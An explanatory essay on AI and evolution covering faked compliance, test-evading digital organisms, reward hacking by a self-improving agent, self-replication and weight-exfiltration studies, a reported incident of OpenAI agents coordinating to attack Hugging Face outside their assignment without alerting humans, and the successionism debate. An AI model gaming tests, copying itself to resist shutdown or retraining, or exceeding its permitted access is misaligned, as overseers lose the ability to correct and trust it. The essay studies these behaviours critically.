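A mild penalty leaves selfishness as the best strategy. A severe one makes faking compliance the best strategy, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant AI by mistake, while AI that fakes successfully escapes punishment. Compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With perfect evaluators, it would be best at any penalty above 10%, so better evaluation helps more than harsher punishment. But if faking were in itself less of a disadvantage than complying, no penalty would make compliance the best strategy. Harris's model is close to that case, since deception there carries no disadvantage in itself.

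Compliance can fade quickly once control ends. If people then helped all AI equally, and compliance reduced an AI's fitness by 5%, the ratio of compliant to selfish AI would fall by about 92% over 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation.

The paper presents its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of *p*, *h* or the costs. The model's assumption about restoration fits present-day AI least well. After an outage, a company usually restores the products that earn it money, which are not always the ones that benefit people most. The model also assumes that people's willingness to reward helpful AI spreads or dies out over human generations, like an inherited trait, whereas a government can change its purchasing rules within a year. The point about shared benefits doesn't depend on either assumption. A company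 that makes its AI safer at its own expense can lose ground to rivals, even if everyone benefits.

### Programs that evolved to pass the test

Experiments on evolving software are much older than language models. In Tierra, the computer world where Tom Ray saw parasites evolve, programs copied themselves and competed, but nobody gave them a goal. Programs in Avida, which researchers began developing in 1993, do the same but can earn extra processor time by performing calculations. Engineers more often write a scoring rule, called a fitness function, and breed whatever scores highest.

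These scores have gone wrong so often that researchers used to swap stories about them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of the stories from 90 submissions. In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving over land, so he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, had to fix one that sorted lists incorrectly. It made the program return an empty list, which the test accepted because nothing in it was out of order. In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in certain files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and every competing program a perfect score.

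Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, observed something more like deception. He was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test by its inputs, which were always the same, and to stop copying themselves during it.

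Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain calculations sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

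Ofria's experiment bears on Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish before it hid its tendencies from its evaluators. His organisms were short programs without motives, and selection still produced versions that behaved differently during tests. His test was also fully automatic, so Harris's proposal to replace human judges with objective tests would not prevent this kind of evasion. Ofria noticed the evasion because he was also measuring how fast the organisms copied themselves outside the test. Developers could similarly check how an AI behaves in use as well as in evaluations, although misbehaviour is usually harder to measure than copying speed.

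Researchers sent in their most surprising cases, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often evolved solutions exploit loopholes. Some of the surprises were welcome. One team evolved ways for a damaged six-legged robot to walk and asked for a gait in which no foot touched the ground, which they expected to be impossible. The simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. With GenProg, researchers eventually got useful repairs by changing the score or blocking certain loopholes, which supports the view that breeders can correct their mistakes once they notice them.

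When AI searches for its own improvements, people may have less time to notice that it is heading towards the wrong target. Lo and Zhao proved that when an agent improves itself towards a slightly wrong target, trying more versions per generation only gets it there sooner, while its measured performance keeps rising. They mention an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

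### Cooperation over generations of language models

Language models used in such experiments have already learned a great deal from human writing, including about cooperation. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether groups of these models would learn to help one another. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received twice that amount. The group would do best if every agent gave generously, but any one agent could do better by keeping its units and accepting gifts.

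No two agents met more than once, so recipients could not repay a gift directly. Donors saw what their partner had given in the previous round, and what that partner's earlier partner had given before that. After the last round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own. The process ran for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. On average, only the Claude groups became more cooperative, and only in three of their five runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. The researchers suspect that cooperation can't grow if initial generosity is below some threshold. GPT-4o agents became steadily more cautious. In sample strategies, their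 opening gift fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the tenth, while Claude's rose from 40% to 62%.

The gap widened when agents could punish a partner by giving up some of their own units to take away twice as many of the partner's. This option seemed to help Claude groups, which almost never used it, but Gemini agents punished their partners in about 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

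Both parts of the Price equation could explain these results. Generosity might spread because generous agents survive more often, or because new agents rewrite the survivors' advice in a more generous way. In Claude's best run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the two effects because they had no comparison group in which survival was random.

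The ranking of the three models is weak evidence about current AI, since companies have replaced all of them. Each group contained copies of a single model, while real markets mix many. The finding that groups playing by the same rules can differ is more likely to apply to current AI. It means that predicting the results of competition requires knowing which models are competing and how they start, as well as the rules. More cooperation isn't always better for people. Vallinder and Hughes point out that AI agents representing rival companies could cooperate to fix prices.

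### Selection in a market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues' October 2026 study of simulated arithmetic markets included the missing comparison group. Unlike the agents in the donation experiment, its agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not know the rules of the competition. Nobody told them how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not scheme to survive.

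The experiment had ten runs under each of three sets of rules. Two of these created markets, in which each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement inherited a reworded version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, two agents chosen at random disappeared, and copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them.

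| Average per run | Fines for wrong answers | Charges for length | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |

Selection was severe. In the market with fines, an agent that was right 37% of the time lost about 215 units a round and could expect to go bankrupt in about five rounds. It needed to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit. In the market that charged for length, only answers shorter than 100 tokens were profitable. The average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, so selection was probably not finished.

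By the end, prompts in the market that charged for length contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell there as a side effect, because language models usually do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Length and accuracy were what biologists call correlated traits, meaning they tend to change together. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between them was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from the market.

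In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, apparently because rewriting a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but it is about half the 57-point rise in the market with fines, so selection may not explain all of the rise in that market. The evidence for selection is stronger in the other market, where accuracy fell to 10% even though rewriting seemed to push it up. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that selection explains the changes in accuracy in both markets and the shorter answers in one, but they can't conclude that it explains the longer answers in the other.

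Lineages followed a similar pattern. In eight of the ten runs where the market charged for length, all the final agents descended from a single founder. That never happened in the neutral condition, where six or seven of the twenty founding lineages usually survived.

The exact figures depend on the set-up. The researchers used one model, turned off its extended reasoning, and chose problems that it got right about half the time in a pilot. In one of the markets, they also set no penalty for wrong answers, although real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten.

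Correlated traits are a more general problem. Most companies that use language models pay by the token, so they already have a reason to prefer agents that write less. Careless agents should lose customers when companies check the results, as they can with much computer code. When checking is difficult or companies don't do it, as with many summaries and much advice, quality could fall without anyone choosing that.

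To find out whether this is happening among deployed agents, researchers would need the two quantities in the Price equation: which agents customers keep and copy, and how prompts change when people rewrite them for other reasons. Pilgrim and colleagues could measure the effect of rewriting because they ran a population without selection. Nobody can remove selection from a real market, so researchers would have to compare markets that reward different things, or follow the same agents before and after a price change.

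## Can AI systems copy themselves, and is copying enough for evolution?

In the experiments on evolving prompts and markets, the researchers' own software did the copying. An AI system that could copy itself would take that step out of human hands, so people who warn about evolving AI often cite tests of "self-replication". The word can mean four things, which make very different demands:

| What "self-replication" can mean | What it needs |
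|---|---|
| Copying its own files on instruction | Permission to read the weights, and disk space |
| Setting up a working copy on another machine | Access to a machine with suitable chips, and the skill to install everything and fix whatever goes wrong |
| Setting up a working copy without an instruction | The same, plus a goal or habit that leads the system to do it |
| Sustaining a growing population | Money or stolen computing power for every copy, and new copies faster than people can shut down old ones |

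Copying a file takes one command, so doing it is little evidence of an AI system's abilities. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT normally can't copy their own weights, because these are stored on company servers that the models can't read. If an agent copied only the software around such a model, the company could still stop the original and the copy together. Researchers have therefore mostly tested open-weight models.

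### Setting up a working copy

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested two models against a fairly demanding standard. The copy had to do everything the original could, keep running afterwards and not depend on the original. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) applied a similar standard to 32 systems. Each was told to copy itself to a machine it could already use, but was given no list of steps, and had ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once. Success rates rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion weights to 123 billion.

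OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, stronger models could complete only a few of the subtasks needed to copy themselves. The software around the models may explain the difference, but the companies had not published enough detail for others to check.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) also tests the skills separately, from obtaining computing power to keeping a copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. That standard is generous, since a model that succeeds only one time in fifteen nearly meets it. To copy itself, a system also has to get every step right in a single run.

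Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told agents to break into a server the researchers had built to be vulnerable and install a working AI system there.

| Model | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
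| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B. Their results show how well a strong model can install an AI system, which need not be a copy of itself.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent in Canada, which set up a copy in the United States. That copy set up another in Finland, which set up another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. A single chain shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often it would. In separate tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If those rates applied to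 continuous attempts, about one attempt in a thousand would produce all three copies.

These servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a single, fairly simple weakness, no defences and the right chips, and the agent knew where to find it. But companies have released stronger models since May, so the success rates are probably out of date.

### Copying without an instruction

Pan and colleagues describe some runs in which a system doing an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut it down, then copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared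 with 0.5% without that training.

In all these cases, the researchers had set up a situation that gave the model a reason to copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, although success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. So far, models' ability to replicate has grown much faster than any sign that they are inclined to do so on their own. But a person can give a model that goal in one sentence, as Air and colleagues did.

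### Sustaining a population

Nobody has shown an AI population that earns enough to cover its own computing costs. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month for each copy. A copy that can't earn this much has to run on someone else's machine without permission, and can do so only until the owner notices.

For the population to grow, each copy must also set up more than one other, on average, before someone shuts it down. That takes more than three attempts on suitable machines at a 33% success rate, and about 17 at 6%. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle, because few servers on the open internet have the necessary chips.

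AI copies could spread before anyone detects them. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If every copy produced one more each day and nobody noticed for ten days, a single copy would become about a thousand, which would be a serious security problem but not yet evolution.

### Why exact copies do not evolve

Copying satisfies only one of Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, heredity. If people delete 900 of 1,000 identical copies, the remaining 100 are no better at avoiding deletion than the others were. They survived by luck, which they can't pass on. In the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and the number of copies is zero when every individual has the same trait, so selection changes nothing.

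Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built a system that meets all three conditions, using language models small enough to train from scratch in every generation. Each model writes a text that is both the program for building its offspring and the offspring's training data. The model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, and its offspring inherit any that don't break the program. Hintze started a population of 100 with a poor copier, which reproduced its text exactly only about 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying had risen to 92% because two helpful mutations had spread to every working model.

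Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly, with small random changes. Most changes that had any effect broke the program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and twelve survived only because a mutation had switched off further mutation, making every later child identical to its parent. Selection often favours accurate copying, and software, unlike organisms, can copy itself perfectly. A population of AI systems could therefore evolve perfect copying and then stop evolving.

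An escaped AI that copied itself exactly would also keep the character its developers had given it. One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. The reader expects escaped AI to stay fairly docile for the same reason. Whether it does depends on how accurately it copies itself. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that had no bearing on which copies survived. After 300 generations, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. Docility could fade in the same way, even if it didn't make copies less likely to survive.

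Evolving large models by retraining them is far too expensive at present. Hintze trained a child model on text written by its parent, a small commercial model with 0.6 billion weights. After about two days of training on a powerful rented chip, the child beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did.

Copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy on material that it inherits and varies would take fewer resources. Hintze did not test this method, and would call it "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. Lewontin's conditions do not depend on that distinction, so selection could still act on the inherited changes.

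Prompts, notes and tools could provide heritable variation too. Air and colleagues' copies differed because the agents installed them in different ways. But each copy passed on the original instruction word for word, and nothing in the results suggests that the differences in installation were heritable or helped any copy to spread.

### What do computer viruses show?

Boudry expects an arms race with feral AI, based on the record of computer viruses and worms, which he calls a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". These programs have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not come close to taking over the internet.

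The record of computer viruses is good evidence that people can live with software that copies itself, but weaker evidence about software that evolves, because viruses rarely evolve. To avoid detection, some rewrite their code each time they spread, but the new version still does the same things. Most real improvements have to wait for programmers to study what failed and write something better.

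Air and colleagues expect an AI worm to find weaknesses its makers didn't know about and to change its methods as defenders respond. Hintze asked nine leading models to write a self-replicating program of the kind used in the experiments. Five wrote a working program whose offspring could also reproduce.

Another of Boudry's readers doubts that a feral AI could hide the enormous amount of computing it would need to improve itself, and Boudry agrees. The objection is strong if the AI has to train a better model, but weaker if it only rewrites its instructions and tools, which takes very little computing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved by changing only the code around its language model.

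Size is a better reason to expect AI to spread less easily than computer viruses. A virus may take up a few kilobytes and run on almost any computer, whereas Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre chips. Defenders can also look for transfers of that much data. Smaller models would spread more easily, but the smallest model to write a working replicator in Hintze's tests had 27 billion weights. So the models that are easiest to copy cannot yet redesign themselves. That may change, since models of about 27 billion weights are already becoming practical to run on the best consumer graphics cards.

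### Was the Hugging Face incident evolution?

In a Democracy Now! interview about the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, Max Tegmark said that the smarter species tends to dominate. He said the attack meant people should see advanced AI as "an alien type of being" that can pursue its own goals. He described a single agent that had worked for four and a half days, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a much larger group.

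OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found each other on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside their assignment, but none tried to alert a human.

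This looks like the behaviour of a social species, but it meets Lewontin's conditions only if the population consists of techniques rather than agents:

| Condition | Among the agents | Among techniques on the message board |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Little in the weights, since about 95% ran the same model, but more in their tasks, budgets and notes | Yes, agents tried many methods and conventions |
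| Heredity | No, because OpenAI launched the agents and METR describes none that copied itself | Yes, agents passed on notes and copied each other's tools |
| Differences in reproduction | No, a successful agent did not lead to more agents like it | Partly, because some techniques spread and others did not |

One agent created a mailbox on the board so that others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. This time the practice spread, and at least one agent said in its reasoning that it was copying the practice. Agents also passed on what they had learned. The one that started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. Agents that arrived after 13 July adopted the first group's method of signing messages.

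The spread of these techniques resembles human culture more than biological descent, since they passed between agents that already existed. METR didn't measure whether better techniques spread further, so chance or the influence of a few busy coordinators may have mattered more than selection.

The agents' willingness to take risks for one another is also hard to explain by natural selection among them. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. Kin selection explains similar sacrifices by worker ants, but these agents had no offspring and neither did their relatives. Their willingness more likely came from training, since one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The message boards probably had a similar origin. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, and new agents built another within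 two days, with no messages from their predecessors to copy. The new agents ran on the same model as their predecessors, so the tendency to build message boards was probably in the weights.

Which agents survived also had little to do with how well they performed. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects an outside process shut them down.

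The clearest case of selection came afterwards, when OpenAI deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to do this, though OpenAI acted only after the damage. A withdrawn model can still influence later ones if developers have trained them on its output, and METR did not investigate whether that had happened here.

METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so it could have missed something. On its evidence, the agents lacked a way to start new agents on other people's machines, which Air and colleagues had already demonstrated in a test. They would not have needed their own weights for that, because an agent could have installed an open-weight model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and given it the notes from the message board. The notes would then have been inherited traits,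 and those that helped agents find more computers would have spread.

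## Should AI succeed humanity?

Researchers who test AI self-replication want to prevent an AI population that nobody can shut down. But some technologists think machines could be humanity's rightful heirs, and that people should accept being replaced or even help bring it about.

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of life. People can predict that outcome without holding this view, as Butler did half in jest and Tegmark does as a warning. Successionists disagree about what the successor should be like and what happens to the people alive when it arrives.

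### Children, cosmic stages, worthy successors and merged minds

The oldest version describes AI as humanity's children. Hans Moravec wrote in 1987 that machines would become something "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). Marvin Minsky asked in *Scientific American* in 1994 whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that much of the fear of AI is a fear that our descendants will have values unlike ours. Given enough time, biological descendants would also differ from us, and we don't usually try to stop that.

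Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that "we should not resist succession". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described AI as part of the fourth stage in the history of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing beings that are designed rather than copied. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this.

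The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI to succeed humanity only if it is a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers instead of settling into one fixed activity. An AI that turned the planet into paperclips would fail the second requirement even if it were conscious and happy.

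Other people hope to become the successors themselves. Moravec also expected human minds to move into machines. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) traces the hope of freeing minds from bodies to him and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Sam Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post, "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." He thought humans would either serve as a biological boot loader for digital intelligence and fade away, or find a way to merge with it, which he preferred.

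### The argument in four premises

Successionists rarely set their case out formally, but most versions use some of these premises:

1. Evolution has a direction, towards greater intelligence, and AI is its next step.
2. More capable minds have more value than less capable ones.
3. Favouring humans because they are human is speciesism, a prejudice comparable to racism.
4. AI will replace humanity whatever people do.

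The conclusion is that people should not resist replacement and perhaps have a duty to bring it about. Sutton relies mainly on the first and last premises, and Faggella on the second.

### Does evolution point towards machines?

Evolution need not favour intelligence for the most intelligent animals alive today to be much more intelligent than anything that lived a billion years ago. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould showed that chance alone would produce the same pattern. Suppose a thousand lineages start at the lowest possible level of complexity, and in every period each moves one step up or down at random, but never below that minimum. After a hundred periods, the average lineage will be about eight steps up and the most complex one more than thirty. Evolution also often removes abilities that no longer help an organism survive or reproduce. For example, tapeworms have lost their guts,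 and many cave fish have lost their eyes.

Even if evolution did favour intelligence, successionists would still have to assume that whatever evolution tends to produce is good. Evolution also produced malaria, which hardly anyone considers good. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in 1893 that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" of evolution, not on imitating it.

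Some writers base the case for AI succession on physics instead of evolution. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes an example from "Beff Jezos", the pseudonymous co-founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Jezos claims that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and convert it to entropy, and that people should help this process along. But a forest fire also converts free energy to entropy very efficiently, and that is no reason to start one. It is also unclear why the process would need human help if the universe favoured it so strongly.

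### Are more capable minds worth more?

Faggella has written of an intelligence "above man as man is above rodents". Many people think a human life matters more than a mouse's, so the comparison has some force. But we don't think a brilliant mathematician's life matters more than anyone else's. If humans matter more than mice, it may be because they can have relationships, plans and a wider range of experiences, and a machine could be far better than us at every task without having any of these. Bostrom describes an economy of highly productive systems with nobody conscious in it, which would be more capable than ours but might have no value.

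Faggella's condition that the successor be conscious would answer this objection, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. Kulveit points out that AI systems can be persuasive without having made much progress in moral philosophy, since some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights. A future system might persuade people that it was a worthy successor when it wasn't, and nobody could reverse the handover after discovering the mistake.

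Even if an AI civilisation would contain far more value than ours, that would be a reason to create it, but a reason to replace humanity only if the two couldn't coexist. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that spread through the solar system would lose very little by leaving people the whole planet. Whether it would choose to do so is a separate question about its goals, but these figures give successionists no reason to want it to take the Earth from people.

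Some successionists don't want to maximise anything. A reader of *Alignment and succession*, a post that criticises successionism, gives replacing every human with a copy of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an example of successionism without that aim. The reader compares this to improving forests, and would happily replace many poor forests with a magnificent one, but not all of them, because "there is value in variety". That reasoning seems to count against replacing every human with copies of one model.

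Michael Druggan, an AI researcher, holds a milder view, at least about the goal. *AI 161 Part 2*, a round-up of AI news, quotes him as saying that humans and superintelligence would coexist peacefully in his ideal future. He thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to justify the risk of extinction, though he doesn't see extinction as a benefit. When someone replied that they would prefer their child to live, he called that selfish. Even if superintelligence is that valuable, his position raises a problem of consent, because the people who would bear the risk include billions who don't share his estimate of its value.

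### Is it speciesist to side with humans?

The charge of speciesism entered AI history through an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. At Musk's birthday party in California in 2015, Musk worried that AI might destroy humanity, and Page is said to have called him a speciesist. Tegmark, who was a guest, described the exchange in *Life 3.0* and called Page's position "digital utopianism", the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and will almost certainly turn out well if people leave it free. According to the translation on 虎嗅网, Musk told the story again in a *Tablet* interview released on 1 December 2026 and said the disagreement led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Page has not given a detailed public account.

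The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that similar interests deserve similar weight, regardless of species. In his view, a pig's pain matters as much as an equal amount of human pain, even though the pig is less intelligent. If an AI could suffer, its suffering would count too. Page would therefore have had a point against anyone who thought machines could never matter morally because they are machines.

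But the same principle is also a reason not to replace humans. Singer originally argued for it to defend animals against humans, a more intelligent species that wanted to use them. Someone who thinks it is wrong for people to destroy gorillas for being less intelligent can't consistently say that AI may destroy people for the same reason. Faggella's ranking of minds, which places humans near rodents, is closer to the attitude Singer was attacking than to his principle.

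Preferring your own kind isn't always prejudice. Parents save their own child first without believing that other children are worth less. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought a human who weighed their case impartially had missed the point, and that the proper question was "Which side are you on?" Critics reply that racists could ask the same question. That is a good objection to using loyalty to justify harming others, but people who object to their own extinction are only defending themselves.

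### Would AI replace humanity anyway?

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. He said that humanity has no single government or shared plan, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

The second and third steps look much stronger than they did a few years ago. The last step assumes that intelligent systems will want resources or that their owners will keep handing over power, but anyone making the second-species argument has to prove this. The first step, the lack of a world government, makes AI hard but not impossible to stop. Scientists have known how to clone mammals since the 1990s, and they cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. The precedent is imperfect because a country gains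 little by cloning people and could gain a great deal from better AI.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) rejects his former view that AI is humanity's successor. He thinks machines will surpass people in every ability that matters, because people always want better machines, but that the same self-interest will stop people from funding their own replacement. He considers the objection that people might give up control gradually, through many small, sensible-looking decisions. He finds this possible but unconvincing, partly because many people may use advanced technology to become healthier humans instead of leaving humanity behind. However, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, competing companies and governments can produce a result that none of their owners would have funded, so self-interest is a weaker safeguard than Shapiro hopes.

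Even if replacement were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as the certainty of death does not make death good. Inevitability would also undermine the supposed duty to help, since replacement would happen without that help. The Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this problem by arguing about timing. They wrote of automation that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. But whoever develops the technology first may also influence what it is like, in which case the choice is about more than timing.

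### Descendants or replacements?

Comparing AI to children makes AI replacing humanity sound like something that already happens in every family, but AI would differ from children in several ways. Kulveit quotes Sutton as saying that "we don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled" and that AI will be no different.

Children usually take their parents' place when the parents die, not by removing them. If AI displaced people who would otherwise have lived on and had children, it would end those families. Children also resemble their parents without anyone having to engineer it. Almost any baby will develop attachment, pain and some sympathy for others, whereas developers have to train any counterparts into an AI. And because a few companies make AI and most people will have no part in deciding what it is like, calling it the offspring of humanity overstates how many people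 are its parents.

Hanson's version is harder to dismiss. A person from the year 1000 might be appalled by our religion, politics and family life, and our own descendants in a thousand years might appal us. If so, he can ask why it is worse for values to change through AI than through children. One answer is that each human generation has lived alongside the next for decades, argued with it and taught it, so the people affected by the change took part in it. A transition to AI that took five years would leave no time for that. Hanson could reply that the problem is then speed, and that a slower transition would be acceptable. Many critics of successionism would agree with him about the distant future. Kulveit, for example, allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover.

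His best objection builds on that concession. He says successionists often defend a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then act as if they had established a much bolder one, that the forms of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Moravec's proud parents and Faggella's worthy successor fall under the first claim. The AI that competing companies would produce in the next few years might resemble neither.

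### Why does the idea spread?

Kulveit mainly examines why people adopt successionism, whether or not it is true. He treats ideas as subject to selection, with those that relieve discomfort more likely to spread. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good people, be on the right side of history and look forward to the future. Successionism lets them do all three by presenting the replacement of humanity as a noble achievement, which makes the builders heroes and the loss a kind of progress.

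Most of the ideas and attitudes behind support for AI succession were already popular. Kulveit lists disgust at human cruelty, the struggle against racism, belief in progress, and the Italian Futurists' admiration for speed and power. He adds that AI personas can now spread these ideas. A chatbot character that says it is conscious may win a user's protection and attention, so talk of AI rights and human–AI partnership helps such characters survive. Companies counteract this by training their products to appear harmless and content.

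Several commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that this kind of explanation can discredit any belief. One noted that Tyler Cowen had suggested people worry about AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they have secret, important knowledge. Kulveit replied that successionism is a special case, because it doesn't help people predict events or work together and almost no philosophers endorse it. He thinks people can easily find clever-sounding reasons for nearly any view about ultimate value, so they tend to find reasons for what they already wanted to believe.

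His account makes a testable prediction that successionism should be most common among the people closest to building advanced AI, because they should feel the most discomfort. But finding that pattern wouldn't confirm his account, since people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to join AI companies. Either way, the origins of a belief don't show that it is false, so the premises of successionism still have to be judged on their merits.

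### Does the word hide related views?

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Torres (2026) objects to the label "AI successionism", which writers such as the statistician Olle Häggström had recently taken up. Torres thinks it directs attention to people who want AI to displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island", and away from a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to become posthuman themselves. Members of that group often reject AI successionism, but Torres argues that their plans would still end with biological humans gone.

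The argument is that we should create or become a new posthuman species, and that this species should then replace ours. Someone who accepts only the first claim holds what Torres calls the "coexistence view". But Torres considers coexistence wholly implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to beings with vastly greater minds and would use up resources those beings wanted.

The examples include Altman, who signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for later digitisation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that digital copies of minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Amodei also said this carries risks, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

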